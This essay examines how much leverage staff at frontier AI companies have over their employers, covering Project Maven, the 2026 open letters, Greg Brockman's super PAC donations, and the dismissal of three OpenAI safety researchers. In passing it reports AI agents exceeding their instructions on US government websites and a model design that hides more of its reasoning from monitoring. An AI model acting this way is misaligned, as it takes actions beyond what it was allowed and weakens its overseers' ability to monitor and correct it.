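The researcher on a visa is as hard to replace as her colleague, but the company knows how much she would risk by quitting and doubts that she will. The junior engineer might actually leave, but the company can replace her because hundreds of people want her job.

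The company's belief about *p* matters more than its true value. Someone who objects to every frontier AI company has a poor outside option. This weakens her position, as it would in bargaining over pay, unless the company thinks she would quit without another job lined up, as Jacob Coxon did. Outside options can also improve suddenly. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft promised a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Fortune (2023) credits the resulting threat of a mass departure with bringing him back.

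Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that public criticism has worked partly because companies are scared that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep employees and recruit new ones.

Ordinary technology workers have much less of this power. In May 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of its workforce, and more than 1,600 of its employees have signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI. One organiser in London, interviewed for *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), would speak only anonymously for fear of reprisal.

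### Google and Project Maven

The 2018 protests over Project Maven are the best-known case of staff changing what a technology company does. According to Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, thousands of Google employees signed the open letter, and some also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to plan protests against helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

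Google did change its conduct, but the contract was a tiny part of its business, so giving it up cost little. Palantir took over the work, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, and Maven later used a model made by Anthropic. Google's withdrawal met the demands of employees who wanted to keep their own company out of military work, but not of those who wanted to stop the Pentagon from using AI on drone footage.

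Google dropped the policy in early 2025, less than seven years after adopting it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, denied that the change was a compromise made to build more advanced AI and cited geopolitical uncertainty. Employees who protested also risked losing their jobs. In 2024, Google fired 50 who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

Staff protested again in 2026, when nearly 1,000 people at Google and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter opposing the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work, because they saw no other way to guarantee that Google's AI would not contribute to such harms. Google still signed a deal that allows the Pentagon "any lawful use" of its AI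 in classified work.

Several things may explain why the 2018 protest worked and the later ones did not. Far fewer people signed in 2026, although Google's workforce had roughly doubled. Layoffs and the 2024 firings had probably made people more cautious. The deal was also worth more to Google, because its main rivals were signing similar ones and the government had just punished Anthropic for refusing. In the formula, *p* had fallen and *C* had risen.

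Employers can also respond to a threat to leave by offering more money. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that armed forces would never use the technology and that an independent ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence. Lovely reports that the board met once. When DeepMind's founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and the founders stayed. The higher pay made them less likely to leave but did not change anything they had objected to.

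In May 2026 Google DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise, which Lovely calls a first for a frontier AI company. Workers cited the expected Pentagon deal and Israel's use of Google's technology in Gaza. The vote gives them a way to act together, but there is no sign so far that it has changed a contract.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to refuse the Pentagon's terms, so the refusal is not an example of staff forcing a company to change. Staff may have had more influence afterwards. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's later attempts to settle with the Pentagon, though she doesn't say how.

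### The July 2026 letter

The most widely signed letter of 2026 asked the American government to help develop ways to slow AI development in the future. It made no requests of employers and did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the letter by the day after its release.

A count from the evening of 28 July, reproduced by thezvi, showed large differences between companies. It took the size of each workforce from LinkedIn.

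| Company | Share who had signed | Signatories and workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 of about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 of about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 of about 10,200 |

The employee figures include staff such as salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers was probably higher. Many signatories were senior, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Employees need little courage to sign a letter that their own chief executive has signed, and signing it doesn't threaten the company with their departure. The letter shows that concern about the pace of AI was widespread and respectable inside the companies, but it is poor evidence of what staff can make an employer do against its will.

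Most of what followed was talk. In September, after Coxon's resignation, Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Hassabis also backed the effort, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). A promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing from a company until the others act. Two people told the newspaper that the companies were also worried about competition law.

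Employers also changed some of their conduct. OpenAI paused training of its newest models in July, after the Hugging Face hack, and again on 28 September, after agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites (The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*). The incidents were reason enough to pause, so it is hard to tell how much staff pressure contributed. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access to its systems much like an employee's, though not to the designs of its models, and outsiders can check whether it does so.

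### How OpenAI's president came to back down

OpenAI employees had a clearer success over political donations. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes strict AI regulation. In May 2026, staff pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about the connection at a meeting one of them called tense.

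OpenAI responded on 1 June with a post saying that it did not direct Leading the Future. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, had previewed the post for staff, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026). Several employees welcomed it. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* pointed out that the post left out Lehane's part in advising on the group's creation. It also quoted an operative at an affiliated organisation describing OpenAI as one of his funders, a claim that OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny.

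By July, seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed partly to counter Leading the Future, according to Fearn (2026), *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. That was less than 1 per cent of what the Brockmans had given, so the donations mattered mainly as a sign of how strongly some colleagues felt.

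In late September Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. In his internal message, which Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* quotes from the New York Times, he wrote that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Executives rarely admit that staff influenced a decision, so this is unusually good evidence that they did. Brockman was also under pressure from outside, and a Democratic congressman credited progressive campaigners with the decision.

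Brockman's decision had little effect on the election. He said only that he had no plans to give more "at this time", and the group kept the first $25 million. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that the group was still spending on at least 48 congressional races in October. The group also had another $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The decision cost OpenAI nothing, since the money was Brockman's.

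Employees told Curi that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting some of it. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the progress of the company's own technology ultimately drove its policy positions. Other people close to the companies said that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to influence its content. These explanations may all be partly true.

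### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, while reporters were writing about the power of OpenAI's researchers, the company dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The three had raised concerns about new model designs that could be more capable but harder to monitor, because the models would write down less of their reasoning. Balesni had promoted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

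The investigation that led to the dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that hid more of its thinking. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, security staff then asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on the encrypted app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies it. About a week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

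OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI has not said publicly what the breach was.

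The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation for their firing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Wang says she was told she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong. Korbak and Balesni believe their safety work was the real reason.

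Outsiders can't settle the matter, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the researchers may not know everything the investigators found. An employer can have a legitimate reason to stop a leak and also be glad to lose persistent critics. OpenAI had an earlier case in 2024, when it fired two researchers, one of them from a safety team, over alleged leaks (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*).

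Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Soon after the dismissals, thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* noted that nobody at OpenAI had commented publicly. The silence is consistent with fear, but people may also have trusted the company's account or not wanted to discuss a personnel matter. Most of the evidence for a chilling effect comes from the people who were fired. Still, staff could become more careful without knowing which account is true, because they know that OpenAI searched personal phones and dismissed three well-known researchers without telling their colleagues exactly why.

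OpenAI did say it agreed with two of the researchers' requests: an industry-wide commitment to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and a larger role for outside assessors. Later that month it disclosed a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research had assessed its safety systems from inside. However, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

### Whether to quit or to stay and organise

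A week after the dismissals, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, publicly asked safety-minded staff to resign. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he wrote that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings and assumed others would fix any problems, because he wanted to continue work he loved. He now thinks this was motivated reasoning. A researcher who stays to influence her employer may be making the same mistake, and meanwhile her work helps the company.

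In November, Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that employees who stay should organise, and that they do not need a formal union to do so. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal project to strengthen safeguards, already supports interested employees. Alexander suggests that such groups could demand information about how companies use their computing power, hold companies to the promises they made in September, and make it harder for them to dismiss people on weak grounds. Even staff who trust their managers might benefit, because outsiders have more reason to believe a promise if an employee will object publicly when the company breaks it.

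Alexander's most ambitious idea is for staff at rival companies to cooperate. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model that hides its reasoning because they fear that Anthropic will do it first. Researchers at both companies could agree to strike if their own employer built such a model, and then neither company would have to fear the other. Alexander admits that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still go ahead.

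American law offers some support for this. The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activity", in which two or more employees act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The limits are serious, though:

- The protection covers pay and conditions, not the general danger of a product. Alexander notes that staff can still strike over safety, but the company could then fire them. Some demands count as both, such as protection for whistleblowers, or limits on AI that would automate researchers' own jobs.
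- The Act does not cover supervisors or managers. Many senior researchers lead teams, so the people with the most leverage may have the least protection.
- An employer may permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions, although it must offer them suitable vacancies later.
- Even a recognised union usually can't make a company bargain over what it builds or whom it sells to.

Competition law is a further risk. It exempts much of what unions do, but courts have refused the exemption to unions that conspire with employers to restrict competition. Alexander accepts that his example could be close to illegal if the two chief executives quietly welcomed the strike. He would still be excited to see staff try, since he expects the publicity to help and any penalty to be weak. A researcher who might lose her job or visa has more reason to hesitate.

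Few people in the industry have experience of organising. Andrias reports that only 1.3 per cent of workers in American professional and technical services belong to a union. Her essay, which Deccan Herald also published as *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, contrasts the United States with much of Western Europe, where unions can bargain for a whole sector.

Organised staff also might not want more caution, as OpenAI's employees showed when they demanded Altman's return. Nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed the July letter when signatures were counted, and most hold stock that would probably fall if the company paused. Alexander expects small groups rather than unions that represent a majority. Small groups avoid this problem but have less authority.

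Resignations leave fewer critics inside the organization, as Hirschman warned. Suppose a team of 100 includes 20 people who are seriously worried, and ten of them quit. If only one of their ten replacements is worried, the team now has 11 worried people. With about half as many people complaining, managers may conclude that the trouble has passed.

Coxon's departure did not have that effect in the short run. Colleagues at Anthropic wrote that he had taken "the group chat public", and researchers at several companies met in encrypted chats and at private dinners to plan what to do. Some then urged executives to pause development. His exit made it easier for others to speak, probably because so many already agreed with him and the public was paying attention. Later resignations may attract less notice.

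Staff may not have to choose immediately. Alexander recommends that anyone considering resignation or whistleblowing talk to Psst, a nonprofit that gives technology workers legal advice. Some people might get what they want by threatening to quit. He warns against complaining internally and later reporting the same problem in secret, because the company can easily guess who reported it.

### How hard top researchers are to replace

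Alexander's argument depends heavily on his claim that good AI researchers are "nearly irreplaceable". Pay supports this to some extent, since companies have offered a few people packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But high pay shows that losing someone would hurt the company, not that the company can't manage without them. Google went on developing Gemini after losing Noam Shazeer, John Jumper and Jeff Dean within three months, and OpenAI chose to lose Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

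The claim that threats to leave change what employers do is more convincing for groups than for individuals. Suppose eight people at a company can run its largest training runs, and it needs at least five. It can cope with the loss of any three, so a threat from one person gives it little reason to change. If four threaten to leave together, the company has to negotiate or stop those runs. Rivals could also hire all four at once, which makes the threat believable, but the four would probably do similar work at the rival.

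The effect of a threat to leave also depends on which researchers make it. If a whole safety team walked out, the company would suffer bad publicity and might struggle to recruit, but it could continue training its next model, and might even have more computing power to do so. A strike could halt development only if enough capabilities researchers joined it, and they are less likely to think that development should stop. Safety staff therefore have the most leverage when capabilities researchers share their concerns, or when laws or customers require work that only the safety team can do.

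AI may soon weaken both groups. Alexander thinks it could start making researchers obsolete as early as 2027, and Lovely expects them to lose their leverage before other workers do. If AI systems let two people do the work of five, the company in the example could lose six of its eight specialists and still continue its training runs. AI agents could also keep experiments going during a strike. For a time, the two specialists the company still needed might have more power than ever because so much would depend on them, but a company can afford to pay two people almost anything to stay.

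Staff who expect to lose their bargaining power have a reason to ask now for measures that would outlast it. A promise to listen to researchers loses much of its value once the company no longer needs them, but a law requiring independent audits would still apply.
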